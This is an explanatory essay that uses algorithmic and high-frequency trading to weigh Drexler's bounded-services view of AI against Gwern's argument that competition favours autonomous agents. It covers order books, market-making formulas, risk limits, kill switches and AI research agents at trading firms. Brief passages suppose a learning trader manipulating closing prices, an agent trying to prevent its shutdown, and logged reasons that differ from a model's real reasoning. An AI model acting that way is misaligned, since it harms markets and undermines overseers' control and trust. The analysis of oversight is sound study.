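# Algorithmic and high-frequency trading as evidence on bounded and autonomous AI

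## What is the dispute, and why look at trading to settle it?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures, currencies and other assets by computer programs that decide the timing, price and size of each order. High-frequency trading is its fastest form, in which programs respond to market events within thousandths or millionths of a second and usually hold assets only briefly. Trading firms have run such programs against one another for decades, with their own money at stake, and they know exactly what each program earns. People who study advanced AI have taken an interest in that record because it bears on their long-running dispute over whether powerful AI can remain a collection of limited services under human direction, or whether competition will push developers towards systems that pursue goals on their own.

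A bounded system is software with a fixed task, a limited set of actions, limits set from outside, and no power to change its own mandate. A spelling checker is a clear example. A persistent goal-pursuing agent keeps a goal over time, chooses its own means and revises its own strategy without new instructions. A program told to make money, left to work out how, and able to rewrite itself would be such an agent. Most of the interesting software falls somewhere between the two.

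### Drexler's case for services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest statement of the services view. It responds to writers who pictured advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that maximises one goal. Its alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is a model in which general capability comes from many task-focused services, including the service of developing new ones. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of a vastly improved Google Translate, which might handle hundreds of languages and multilingual puns better than any person but would still only translate.

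In Section 12 of the report, Drexler discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a self-modifying agent of very broad ability. He writes that people expect such agents either because self-improving AI will produce them almost unavoidably or because they will be too valuable for developers to resist. He replies to the first argument that AI can speed up AI research as a set of separate tools, none of which rewrites itself. On the second, he argues that customers want an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, so they care about the scope, quality, reliability and cost of the service. No single service needs every competence. A developer who hopes to meet every demand needs a general ability to create new services, and can have that without combining them all in one system with its own goals. Military and commercial rivals therefore gain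 from the services, and a unified agent behind them would add little.

Drexler also claims that, for any bounded task, pressure to perform tightens the constraints on a system: "The stronger the optimization, the stronger the constraints." If developers push a component hard to do one job quickly and cheaply, it has no computing time to spare for modelling or searching outside that job. Trading offers a fairly direct test of this claim.

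Drexler discusses speed separately in section 27, where he brings up trading himself. Where fast reaction decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, he expects people to hand control of actions to machines, since those who refuse may lose. He thinks strategy is different because strategic choices are less urgent, carry higher stakes and often rest on criteria that nobody can state exactly. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person excellent options. The person can choose quickly if necessary, and the plan they approve can include instant responses to events. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

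Drexler hedges more than his section titles suggest. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. He also warns that people may release adaptive agents to pursue open-ended goals. His example is "money-maximizers", which makes it awkward to cite trading firms in his support.

Part of his forecast has held up. In *Import AI 441* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a crowd of interacting services. But that concerns what arrived first and leaves open what competition does afterwards. The headline of the same issue, "My agents are working. Are yours?", hints at that competition.

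### The case that agents win

Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Slate Star Codex* review, found most of Drexler's picture persuasive but could not accept one step. He argued that if an agent acting alone would do a job better than an AI service whose plans people review and carry out, somebody will eventually want the agent. He knew that Drexler disagreed but could not see why. Several people who saw a draft still thought agents were the more likely outcome, and many of them pointed to the same essay.

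*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, criticizes a proposal to make AI safe by letting the system only compute, while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern, like others in this debate, calls such a system a Tool AI, and quotes the researcher Holden Karnofsky on how a tool differs from an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool displays the answer and an agent executes it.

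Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by the time the other steps take. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time each decision takes, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of its delay. The program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which Gwern calls a crippling disadvantage.

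If anything, the example understates how much a person slows the process. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to even a simple prompt. If the program they work with responds in ten microseconds (millionths of a second), removing the person would make the process about 20,000 times faster. For a gain that large, a firm might accept a machine whose judgement is worse than the person's. Gwern adds in an aside that the 2012 disaster at Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose software ran out of control, should surprise nobody, because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in its loops.

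Gwern sees chess as a case where programs have already displaced people. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among moves the program proposed. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were deciding games, and the human contribution was shrinking towards preparing the program's openings before play. But preparing openings is strategic work done in advance, without time pressure, much like the work Drexler expects people to keep.

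Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, apart from any advantage in speed, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. The proof is short. An agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool, which means that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must look far enough ahead for its exploration to be worthwhile. Meeting those conditions in a market costs money, since a trader who experiments loses cash on the failed experiments. How often they hold in practice is an empirical question that the proof can't settle.

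Gwern and Drexler disagree about less than the titles of their works imply. A program that quotes prices all day without human approval is not a Tool AI in Gwern's sense, because it acts. It can still be a bounded system, with one job and limits it cannot change, and Drexler's model allows for such agents. Both expect machines to place fast trades unsupervised, so the fact that machines do this fits either view, though people often cite it as evidence for the agent side. The disagreement starts with higher-level decisions about what to trade, how much to risk and when to change the method.

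### How trading entered the argument

*Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), posted on the blog Bayesian Investor soon after Drexler's report came out, considers how much human checks would slow AI down, using a cure for cancer as the test case. Drexler would have people, with a lot of AI help, break that goal into narrower tasks whose safety they could verify, while an agent would go ahead without those checks. The post guesses that checking might delay a cure by anything from hours to months and that most people would accept the wait. It reports finding no realistic example in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, though the cancer case was close enough to be unsettling.

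A reader of the review on an online forum brought up high-speed stock trading. The reader wrote that programs already traded to maximise profit, far faster than people could effectively supervise. Some might already have caused harm, the reader suggested, pointing to the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, though the causes of that crash are more complicated than this suggests. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex review brought up trading for a different reason. This commenter wrote that financial firms already used online learning, in which a model goes on training while in use, and probably ran several models at once. The commenter therefore expected trading AIs to be the first to "evolve" into agents.

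In a separate discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter who worked in high-frequency trading drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same industry. The commenter wrote that it had some of the most autonomous AI then in use, but that the systems were not very sophisticated and were tightly constrained in the actions they could take. These anonymous comments prove nothing by themselves, but they show how both sides could cite the same industry. One commenter had in mind how fast the programs act without supervision, and another how little they can do.

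Bayesian Investor also wrote that if AI developers find they must switch to broad goals to compete, that would be clear evidence that the risks are high and that something is wrong with the services model. The blogger used "narrow goal" to mean something like the goal of software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its earlier state, and gave an agent built to maximise a company's stock price as an example of a broad one. The blogger admitted that memory blurs this distinction, since plenty of narrow software has to remember something. The review also suggests settling part of the dispute by counting the independently trained modules in a self-driving car. More than ten would favour Drexler, and fewer would count against him.

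Trading suits that sort of test, and in one respect it favours the agent side. According to Slate Star Codex, the AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that AI will naturally be better at pursuing objective criteria, such as a corporation's profit, than vague ones, such as social responsibility. Profit is among the most objective criteria, and market prices let a trader measure it every second. If a broad goal is easy to give an AI anywhere, it should be easy in trading. But a trader needs only a few simple actions, so a trading system is easier to keep narrow than, say, an AI manager.

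### How a market works, in one small example

An exchange keeps an order book for each asset, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Price | Shares wanted by buyers | Shares on offer from sellers |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | 600 |
| $10.03 | | 400 |
| $10.02 | | 200 |
| $10.00 | 300 | |
| $9.99 | 500 | |
| $9.98 | 800 | |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $10.00. The ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here $10.02. The two-cent gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint, $10.01, is a rough estimate of the share's current value.

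An investor who wants 500 shares at once buys the 200 offered at $10.02 and then 300 of those offered at $10.03. The average price is $10.026, and the ask has risen to $10.03 for the next buyer. Because large orders push the price against the people who place them, big investors use execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into small ones to limit its effect on the price. An execution algorithm that spends a whole day selling a pension fund's holding is an example of algorithmic trading but not of high-frequency trading.

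Many of the standing offers in a real order book belong to market makers, who offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker who buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 makes $2. The danger is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows more than you. If news makes the share worth $10.07, anyone who has seen it will buy at $10.02, and a market maker who has not yet changed the offer loses five cents on every share sold.

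A little algebra gives the market maker's problem. Let *h* be half the spread, *J* the distance that the price moves on news, and *p* the fraction of trades in which the other side already knows the news. Measured from the midpoint, an ordinary trade earns *h* per share and a trade with an informed customer loses *J* − *h*. The average result per share is

(1 − *p*)*h* − *p*(*J* − *h*) = *h* − *pJ*.

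With a half-spread of one cent and a price move of six cents, the market maker breaks even when *p*, the share of customers who are informed, is one in six, and loses money when it is higher. Widening the full spread from two cents to four would raise the break-even share to one in three, but rivals quoting a two-cent spread would then take the ordinary customers.

The other remedy is to withdraw stale offers before anybody can trade on them, which depends on latency, the delay between an event in the market and a system's response to it. If a market maker needs 50 microseconds to cancel an offer and a rival needs 30 to buy at the old price, the rival trades first. A market maker who sought a person's approval for each cancellation would lose every such race, so Gwern's point about delay is right in this part of finance.

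High-frequency traders, many of whom are market makers, compete in these races with their own capital. They send very large numbers of orders, cancel most of them, and try to end the day holding little. They account for a large part of the volume in the big share and futures markets, though the figure depends on whether it includes fast trading desks inside banks as well as specialist firms. Fast and slow programs can both run a strategy, which is a rule or model that turns market data into orders and has its own capital and limits. The strategy trades on a signal, which is a prediction of price movement.

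### Five features to look for

"Autonomous" covers several things that can vary separately, as the disagreement among the forum commenters showed. It helps to split the question into five features that an observer could check for any trading system. Neither Drexler nor Gwern made forecasts about trading in this much detail, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Feature | What an observer can check | If Drexler is right | If Gwern is right |
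|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Which markets, order types and sums of money the system can use | Narrow, and still narrow as the system improves | Widens over time, because each restriction costs profit |
| Memory and planning | How much the system retains and how far ahead it plans | As long as the task needs and no longer | Lengthens, because learning by experiment pays off late |
| Who sets the goal | Who wrote the target, and how broad it is | People set specific targets, such as predicting a price one second ahead | The target drifts towards "make money" |
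| Who may change the strategy | Who approves new models, code and settings | A separate development process, with people choosing | The system revises its own methods as it trades |
| Who can stop it | Who holds the control, and how quickly it works | People, helped by software that the strategy cannot alter | People in name, though too slow or too trusting to use it |

For the range of actions, the relevant evidence is whether firms widen it over time. A program that can only send and cancel orders in one share has a very narrow range, however fast it acts. Gwern's argument implies that firms would keep widening it, letting programs trade in more markets, borrow money, buy new data and perhaps commission research. If the best firms instead improve their programs for years but leave their permissions about the same, that favours Drexler's claim that optimisation sharpens a system's focus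 on its task.

A trading model can learn from ten years of prices and still look only a second ahead, so a long memory does not imply long-term planning. Bayesian Investor quotes Drexler as expecting practical tasks to be naturally bounded in scope and duration. A trade that lasts seconds easily fits that description, but a program that accepts losses this month to learn something useful for next month would not.

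The proposed warning sign about broad goals belongs to the third feature. Gwern argues that nobody wants excellent advice on which stock to buy for a few microseconds; people want "a money pump spitting cash at us". That is surely true of a trading firm's owners, but it may not be true of the target inside each program. A firm can make money by using one model for a forecast, another to get a good execution price and a person to decide how much to risk.

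Changes of strategy may be the hardest feature to score. Drexler expects AI to automate the development of AI, so the fact that a firm's models retrain themselves every night does not alone refute him. In his model, the system that develops a product stays distinct from the product. The test is whether a new version must pass tests and an approval outside the system that will use it, or whether the trading program can deploy its own revisions.

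Trading firms commonly use two devices to stop a system. A risk limit is a cap on positions, orders or losses that a strategy cannot raise by itself, and a kill switch is a control that cancels a system's orders and stops it trading. An observer learns little from the mere fact that a firm has a kill switch. Gwern expects overseers to lose their skills once they have little left to do, like drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking, and eventually to approve whatever they are shown. The useful measurements are how long a faulty program ran before somebody halted it, and whether a limit outside the program took effect before any person acted.

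Firms could also keep their systems tightly bounded for reasons other than Drexler's. Gwern lists legal regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that may slow the adoption of agents while the pressure to adopt them continues. From the outside, a firm that restricts its programs because a regulator requires it looks the same as one that does so because restricted programs make more money.

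## How does an automated trading system work, and what limits it?

The restrictions are easier to see inside a trading firm, because engineers build the system in stages and know what each stage may do. Doss's *Production Engineering When Trading Billions of Dollars a Day* outlines the system at Jane Street, a firm that trades with its own money. A trading strategy takes in market data and decides on trades. A program called an order engine sends them to the exchange, and a record of the resulting positions feeds back into the strategy.

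### One decision, from data to record

Suppose a market-making program placed some of the offers in the earlier order book, offering to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and to sell 100 at $10.02. The investor's order for 500 shares buys the 100 that the program was selling.

The exchange publishes these trades and the updated order book. The software decides almost nothing at this stage, since people have chosen which exchanges it takes data from and which tests the data must pass. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, suggests comparing each price with the previous one and with an average, and checking how old it is. If a price looks wrong, the system should block orders while somebody investigates.

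Next, a model turns the data into a signal, such as a prediction that the midpoint will rise by half a cent over the next second. The software computes the prediction, but people decided what to predict, what data to use and what kind of model to build. In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research at Jane Street, says on the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads, that the models range from simple linear regression to deep neural networks (*Finding Signal in the Noise*, 2025). Cho also mentions the "hundreds of parameters" that control a mature trading system, to which a researcher might add a couple.

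The program then calculates new quotes. It has just sold 100 shares, so it might raise its bid to $10.01 to buy them back sooner, and its offer to $10.04. It can revise these prices any number of times. People wrote the formula that weighs the forecast against the position, and they set the largest position the program may hold.

To place the new quotes, the program cancels its old bid and sends two orders. A simple order contains little more than a side (buy or sell), a quantity, a symbol for the share, a price and a currency. The program fills in these fields, using only the order types its programmers provided for.

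Before an order leaves the firm, pre-trade checks compare it with fixed limits that the strategy cannot override, and reject it if it breaks one. Even a simple order can do a lot of damage. According to Doss, a trader at the Japanese firm Mizuho meant to sell one share at 600,000 yen in December 2005 but instead offered 600,000 shares at one yen. The exchange did not accept the trader's attempt to cancel, and the firm lost 27 billion yen. A sensible cap on order size would catch this mistake whether a person or a program made it.

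The exchange runs its own checks, then matches the order or adds it to the book. After a trade, the firm's systems update the position record and send it to the strategy, regulators, and the clearing firms that help settle trades. In Signals and Threads' *Solving Puzzles in Production* (2024), Jane Street engineer Liora Friedberg explains that a trade can arrive with a combination of attributes that the record-keeping system has never processed. The software cannot process it, so people from the operations team decide how to handle it.

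People have the most discretion when monitoring the system. At Jane Street, traders watch profits and the effect of the firm's orders on the market, while technical staff watch the machines. Doss says the firm basically does not trade without monitoring and would rather lose a trading system than the system that monitors it.

### A market maker in two formulas

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, work out mathematically how a market maker should set its quotes. Their system chooses only two prices at each moment, one for buying a share and one for selling a share. In their model, the market price moves at random, and the system does not forecast its direction.

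Its goal is to maximise the expected value of −exp(−γ(*X* + *qS*)) at a closing time *T*. Here *X* is cash, *q* is the inventory (the number of shares held) and *S* is the midpoint at the close, so *X* + *qS* is the system's final wealth. The exponential makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, and γ sets how much more. Four other symbols describe the market and the clock:

- *s* is the current midpoint.
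- σ is volatility, roughly how many dollars the price moves in a session.
- *T* − *t* is the time left, as a fraction of the session.
- *k* measures how quickly trade dries up as a quote moves away from the midpoint. With *k* = 1.5, each extra dollar of distance cuts the rate of trades to less than a quarter.

The approximate solution is

reference price = *s* − *q*γσ²(*T* − *t*)

total spread = γσ²(*T* − *t*) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/*k*)

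and the system quotes half the spread on either side of the reference price.

Under this goal, holding *q* shares until the close is worth their market value minus a penalty of ½γ*q*²σ²(*T* − *t*). With *s* = 100, γ = 0.1, σ = 2, *k* = 1.5 and a full session left (*T* − *t* = 1), an inventory of five shares is worth $500 − $5 = $495. Four shares are worth $396.80, so selling one is worthwhile only above $98.20. Six are worth $592.80, so buying one more is worthwhile only below $97.80. The reference price, 100 − 5 × 0.1 × 4 = $98, is halfway between these break-even prices.

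The first term of the spread is the 40 cents between the break-even prices. The second term, about $1.29, is the system's profit margin. A wider margin would earn more per trade but bring fewer trades, and the formula gives the best balance between the two. The total spread is about $1.69, which puts the quotes at about $97.15 and $98.85.

With no inventory, the quotes would be $99.15 and $100.85. Holding five shares moves both down by $2, so the system offers to sell below the market's midpoint. With the settings in Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, which divide the session into 200 steps, holding five shares cuts the chance of buying another in the next step from about 20% to 1% and makes a sale certain. On a real exchange, such a low offer would usually trade at once with the best buyer, so a working version needs extra rules to handle it.

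The penalty shrinks as the close approaches. Halfway through the session, the same five shares lower the reference price by only $1. At the close they don't lower it at all, because the model assumes that the market maker can sell any remaining shares at the midpoint, which real market makers can't count on. In *Buy Low Sell High*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Ricci model a very fast market maker that trades for at most one day and brings its inventory to zero by the end.

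Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulated sessions for each of three values of γ. They compared their system with one that quotes the same average spread but always centres it on the midpoint.

| γ | Average profit with inventory penalty | Standard deviation | Average profit without penalty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.6 | 8.7 | 68.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 6.6 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
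| 1 | 31.4 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 |

At γ = 0.1, the penalty reduces average profit by about 5% and roughly halves the variability of profit. At γ = 1, it reduces average profit by more than a quarter. The simulations leave out customers who know more than the market maker, so the simulated profits are weak evidence of what the method would earn in practice.

Someone has to decide how much profit to give up for steadier results. The paper represents this choice with γ and takes its value as given. Hummingbot's *Guide to the Avellaneda Stoikov Strategy*, written for users of a program that runs trading bots, explains that they can set γ and the length of the session themselves, while volatility comes from the market. The program can also calculate γ automatically, which leaves that decision to software.

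The system maximises an objective but plans only as far as the market close. Its quotes depend on the midpoint, the inventory and the time left, but not on its cash, so losing money in the morning does not make it take bigger risks in the afternoon. Setting its two prices cannot change its risk aversion γ, the closing time or the task. For markets that never close, Avellaneda and Stoikov describe a version with no end date, but somebody must choose the inventory cap in its formula.

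### Limits outside the strategy

A penalty for inventory discourages large positions but doesn't forbid them, so firms also set hard limits. FIA's guide describes the usual ones. One is a cap on order size, and the system should refuse to trade anything without one. Another is a position cap, which counts orders still waiting to trade as well as shares already held. If the cap is 1,000 shares and a program holds 700 with orders out to buy 200 more, the check rejects a new order for 200.

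FIA (2020) advised firms to put a price collar on their trading systems, an upper and a lower bound on the price of any order they can send. Order-rate limits, or throttles, cap the number of messages a program sends each second, though FIA says they should never block a cancellation, because the firm would then be stuck with orders it wants to withdraw. FIA also recommends limiting how many times a strategy can trade and re-enter the market without human intervention. Once a strategy reaches the limit, the system should disable it until an authorised person turns it back on.

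Daily loss limits often leave more to judgement. FIA wants alerts to go out before the loss reaches the limit, so that the firm and its broker can discuss what to do. A rule that positions must be flat (zero) at the close also limits the damage from a bad decision, because the firm isn't exposed to news that can move prices while the market is shut.

FIA treats the kill switch as a last resort, and says that good pre-trade checks at every level may make it redundant. Some kill switches still let a firm send orders that reduce its risk. If a broker has used the switch on a customer, the customer should not be able to reverse it. Some exchanges offer to cancel a firm's orders automatically when its connection drops. FIA wants this to stay optional because cancelling sometimes adds risk, such as when a firm loses an order that would have offset a position it already holds.

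The crudest kill switch for an automated trading system is unplugging the machine. According to one unconfirmed story, Jane Street kept its first computing cluster in the office so that someone could do this. The firm now has too much hardware for that method. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes 4,032 graphics processors in 56 racks at a site in Texas.

Doss uses a realistic example, pieced together from several incidents, to show why limits belong outside the strategy. An exchange moves some shares to a new data feed, and the firm misses the change. When the market opens, its programs trade those shares on the previous day's closing prices, and every system appears healthy. At 9:31 traders begin to receive alerts for trades that look too profitable. At 9:32 the order engine halts automatically because it has produced too many of these alerts.

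A loss limit inside the strategy could easily have missed this. If a program values a share at yesterday's $12 and buys it at today's $10, its accounts show a $2 profit. The order engine did not detect that the prices were old either, but its designers had assumed that too many trades that looked very good meant a mistake. It stopped trading before the engineers, who first suspected an unrelated software change, had found the cause. Even so, Doss says the damage was done by 9:31, because the firm had missed the opening, one of the busiest moments of the day.

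For the same reason, Jane Street has different teams write risk checks for the trading system, the order engine and a separate risk enforcer. Doss warns that the checks can still fail together if they rely on the same data. Limits are also kept outside the strategy because it may know only its own position, while the firm has to add up the positions of many strategies. FIA also wants staff independent of trading to manage position limits where possible, to avoid conflicts of interest, since a trader may gain from a bigger position.

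Virtu Financial, a large US market maker, says in its annual report (*Form 10-K*) for 2025 that every message leaving its trading environment passes through preset controls, some of which lock a strategy until a person resets it. The firm says its approach to risk adds some latency and can cost it outsized returns when markets are extremely volatile, but it considers the trade-off necessary. Such limits are common. In an industry survey reported by Markets Media, every trading firm that responded used caps on order size, data checks and limits on repeated trades. US and European rules also require some limits, and the US rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software ran out of control in 2012.

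### Scoring the system

A market maker of this kind, with the usual limits around it, scores as follows on the five features.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Narrow | It sends and cancels orders in approved assets, within caps |
| Memory and planning | Short | It uses the price, its inventory and the clock, and plans only to the close |
| Who sets the goal | People | They write the objective and choose how heavily to penalise risk |
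| Who may change the strategy | Mostly people | Software may update some settings, but the program cannot replace its own method |
| Who can stop it | Outside software, then people | Automatic limits act first, and staff decide when to restart |

All five scores favour Drexler, but some are firmer than others. "Narrow" describes what the program can do in each market, and a narrow system can still trade in many markets. Virtu Financial, for example, trades more than 50,000 securities. The score for changing the strategy is the least certain, because it describes the program only while it runs. If another program designed, tested and installed its replacement with nobody checking, the market maker would look the same, but the firm would have handed over much more control.

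### Is "maximise profit" already an agent's goal?

One could object that a system built to maximise profit already pursues a very broad goal. Avellaneda and Stoikov call theirs an "optimizing agent". Such a system also acts without human approval, so it is not a tool in Gwern's sense.

The system's goal is much narrower than "make money". A person told to make money might borrow more, buy better data, switch to another market or try to stop the boss from closing the business. The market maker can only compare pairs of prices, using a fixed model of how the market responds to them. That model doesn't represent the system being switched off, so no quote can score better by making a shutdown less likely. The system also can't choose new kinds of means or revise its own strategy, which are both part of the definition of a persistent goal-pursuing agent.

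This answer depends as much on the model's fixed picture of the market as on the narrow choice of actions. The model values leftover shares at the closing midpoint and leaves out the effect that the market maker's own orders can have on that price in a real market. If a firm replaced the formulas with a system that learned from experience, and kept the same goal, the system might learn to buy just before the close to push up the value of the shares it already holds, which would be market manipulation. Caps on orders and positions would make this less profitable but would not rule it out.

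The objection is much stronger when applied to the whole firm. A trading firm pursues profit for decades, tries many ways to earn it and replaces strategies that stop working. Its programs do part of that work, and how far the firm's success supports Drexler or Gwern depends on how much people still do.

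## Who decides what at a leading quantitative trading firm?

A quantitative trading firm relies mainly on mathematical models to choose its trades. Since programs place the orders, most of the staff's work is deciding which programs to run and with what settings. Several leading firms have described this work in public, and some have begun giving parts of it to AI agents. In the industry, an agent usually means a language model that can use software tools and carry out a long task with little supervision. This definition is looser than that of a persistent goal-pursuing agent, since the model may work alone for hours, but on a task that a person set and with permissions it cannot change.

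### From an idea to a running strategy

In the March 2025 interview on Signals and Threads, Cho describes four stages of research at Jane Street: exploring an idea, collecting data, building a model and putting the model into production. Cho's example is a pension fund that places very large orders when it rearranges its investments every quarter. A market maker who trades with the fund on an anonymous exchange sees somebody buying repeatedly, can't rule out that the buyer knows something, and quotes more cautious prices. A market maker who knows the customer can quote better prices. In the earlier example, the market maker needed a half-spread of one cent when one customer in six was informed. If the chance is only one in sixty, a tenth of a cent is enough, before allowing for the risk of holding such a large position.

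Researchers begin by looking up the fund's published holdings, seeing how these change from quarter to quarter and guessing what orders to expect. They might suspect that most of the fund's trades barely move prices but that its trades in one odd holding move them a lot.

To test this, they collect the dates, times and sizes of past trades and the price changes around them. Companies split their shares and change their ticker symbols, which produces false price jumps in the raw data. A researcher who studies only shares that exist today leaves out every company that has since disappeared. Jane Street's own tools now deal with most of these problems. Cho estimates that a study that once took a week now takes ten minutes, but finds it scary that so many people no longer need to think about the details.

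At the modelling stage, people choose what to predict, which features to use and how complex the model should be. With only a handful of data points, they need something like linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum. Larger datasets can support a neural network, but then nobody can judge the model by whether it makes sense, so researchers have to test it on data it was not trained on. Cho warns that this test can become unreliable without anyone noticing if colleagues have already tried similar ideas on the same data.

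Cho says that the work is only half done when a model's predictions look good. Someone still has to decide how to trade on them and connect the model to the live trading system, which often means rebuilding a quick experiment in that system's stricter programming language. Ron Minsky, who hosts the podcast and co-heads Jane Street's technology group, adds that most research ideas are bad. In this account, software assembles the data and fits the model, while people choose the question, discard the failures and decide whether to risk the firm's money on a result.

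### Adjusting the systems by hand

Jane Street's traders also write code and do research. Their work during live trading includes taking calls from clients, and Minsky describes it more broadly as understanding what is happening in the markets and adjusting the firm's systems accordingly. In some of those systems a delay of ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second) matters, so people can't take part in individual decisions. Other decisions are slow enough for people to think about.

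Cho's example of an adjustment is the Covid pandemic, which had almost no precedent in past data. If a model was simple and its builders understood why it worked, they could reason about how the pandemic would change the effect it relied on and alter the parameters themselves. Minsky suggests calling this kind of understanding "interventional interpretability". Cho says it becomes harder as models grow more complex, and calls this an uncomfortable realisation for the firm.

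This loss of control can happen even when there is plenty of time. The overseer in Gwern's trading example was too slow, but a trader with a whole afternoon may still not know which of a neural network's parameters to change. That leaves blunter measures, such as trading less or switching the model off.

Hudson River Trading seems to have gone further in this direction than its rival Jane Street. In its job advertisement *AI Researcher* (2026), the firm writes that its trading teams use its most powerful models to "drive a significant fraction of our trading", without giving the fraction. It calls them "foundation models for markets", after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They train on vast amounts of market data and predict the market's future state. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Foundation Models for Automated Trading*, Khoury puts the data at the equivalent of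 trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

Spoken Goods' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025) summarizes an interview with Iain Dunning, the firm's head of AI, on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. According to the summary, large models have entirely overtaken the older method of designing each feature by hand, and staff often cannot interpret the results. But a model only produces a plan. Separate layers of software, which people audit heavily, check the risks and carry out the plan. No neural network sends orders directly to an exchange, and staff check the models' output every day.

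These models learn from a very wide range of data but have very little power to act on it, a combination that Drexler's model allows. How little depends on what Dunning means by a plan. If a trading model predicts a price and other software works out the size and timing of the trades, people have still designed most of the decision process. If the plan already specifies what to buy and how fast, the outer layers can do little more than veto it.

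### Agents that do the research

Man Group, a large investment manager, has given software a much bigger role in research. Its strategies usually hold assets for days, weeks or months, so it competes less on speed than Jane Street or Hudson River Trading. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager there, described its AlphaGPT system in an AI Street interview, *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. The system uses general-purpose language models from outside the firm, with a great deal of Man Group's own knowledge added to their instructions. It proposes a signal, writes the code and runs a backtest, which simulates how the signal would have performed on past data. People see the output only after the backtest. Fang says the system produces workable ideas in minutes, while a person would need days.

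Man Group requires the system to state its hypothesis and an economic reason for it before the backtest, and doesn't let it change either afterwards. The same rule applies to human researchers, because anybody who tests enough ideas will find some that worked by luck. Suppose a system tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are profitable, and the backtest passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the worthless ones. Then 16 good ideas and 49 worthless ones pass, so three-quarters of the survivors are flukes. If the system could reverse a signal's direction after seeing the result, about twice as many worthless ideas would pass. Testing ideas faster also produces more flukes that somebody has to catch.

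Catching them is mostly a job for people. Developers read the code line by line, and an investment committee decides whether the firm can trade on the signal. After that, monitoring tools compare the signal's live results with the research and track how quickly its profits fade. Fang also says the agents log a reason for every choice, which gives more visibility than a human researcher usually does. Those logs are useful, but the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its decision.

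In July 2026, Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, described on the Odd Lots podcast what appears to be the same system. According to an edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, separate agents propose ideas, write code, fetch data and evaluate one another's work. By then, the firm had been building the system for about a year and a half, and 15 or 20 models that began as the AI's ideas had received the human committee's approval to trade clients' money. Collier did not say how many the committee had rejected, so the figure shows that the system works but is little evidence of how strict the committee is.

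Fifteen or twenty models in a year and a half is about one a month, which a committee can easily handle. The delay is small too, since a week of review uses up about 2% of the life of a signal that stays useful for a year. But Amdahl's law still limits how fast the firm can find new signals. If review takes a fifth of the time between an idea and its approval, instant research would make the whole process only five times faster. The pressure on reviewers will therefore grow as the agents improve, even though a single decision can wait.

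Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, said the firm's total consumption of AI tokens had risen 86-fold since January, and that agents were increasingly driving the spending. The firm had not yet decided which department owned the agents' workflows. Fernando also wants to hire people who are happy not to be "in the loop" and would rather oversee a process from end to end. That is hard to reconcile with reading code line by line, although a firm could reasonably use each approach for work of different importance.

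AlphaGPT fits Drexler's forecast closely. It is a service that develops other services, which are separate from it, and people choose which ones to use. It also resembles the middle stage of Gwern's chess story, when grandmasters picked among moves the program had proposed. The next important question is whether the committee's choices beat the system's own ranking. Man Group could test this by tracking how the signals its committee rejects would have performed.

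Other leading firms describe more modest uses. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026), a report on a New York conference, describes a system at the hedge fund Bridgewater that draws on more than 100 million documents to suggest research questions. The system gives investors summaries and evidence, and the investors decide which questions to pursue. Bridgewater also uses the documents to generate economic forecasts and investment signals, which is closer to Man Group's use of AI.

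Citadel Securities, a large market maker, presented software that reads staff messages, meeting notes and code changes to find projects in trouble. In a test on past records, 18 of 100 apparently healthy projects that it flagged ran into difficulty within three months, compared with 10 of 100 that it did not flag. Most of its warnings were false alarms, so a manager would have to investigate each one before acting.

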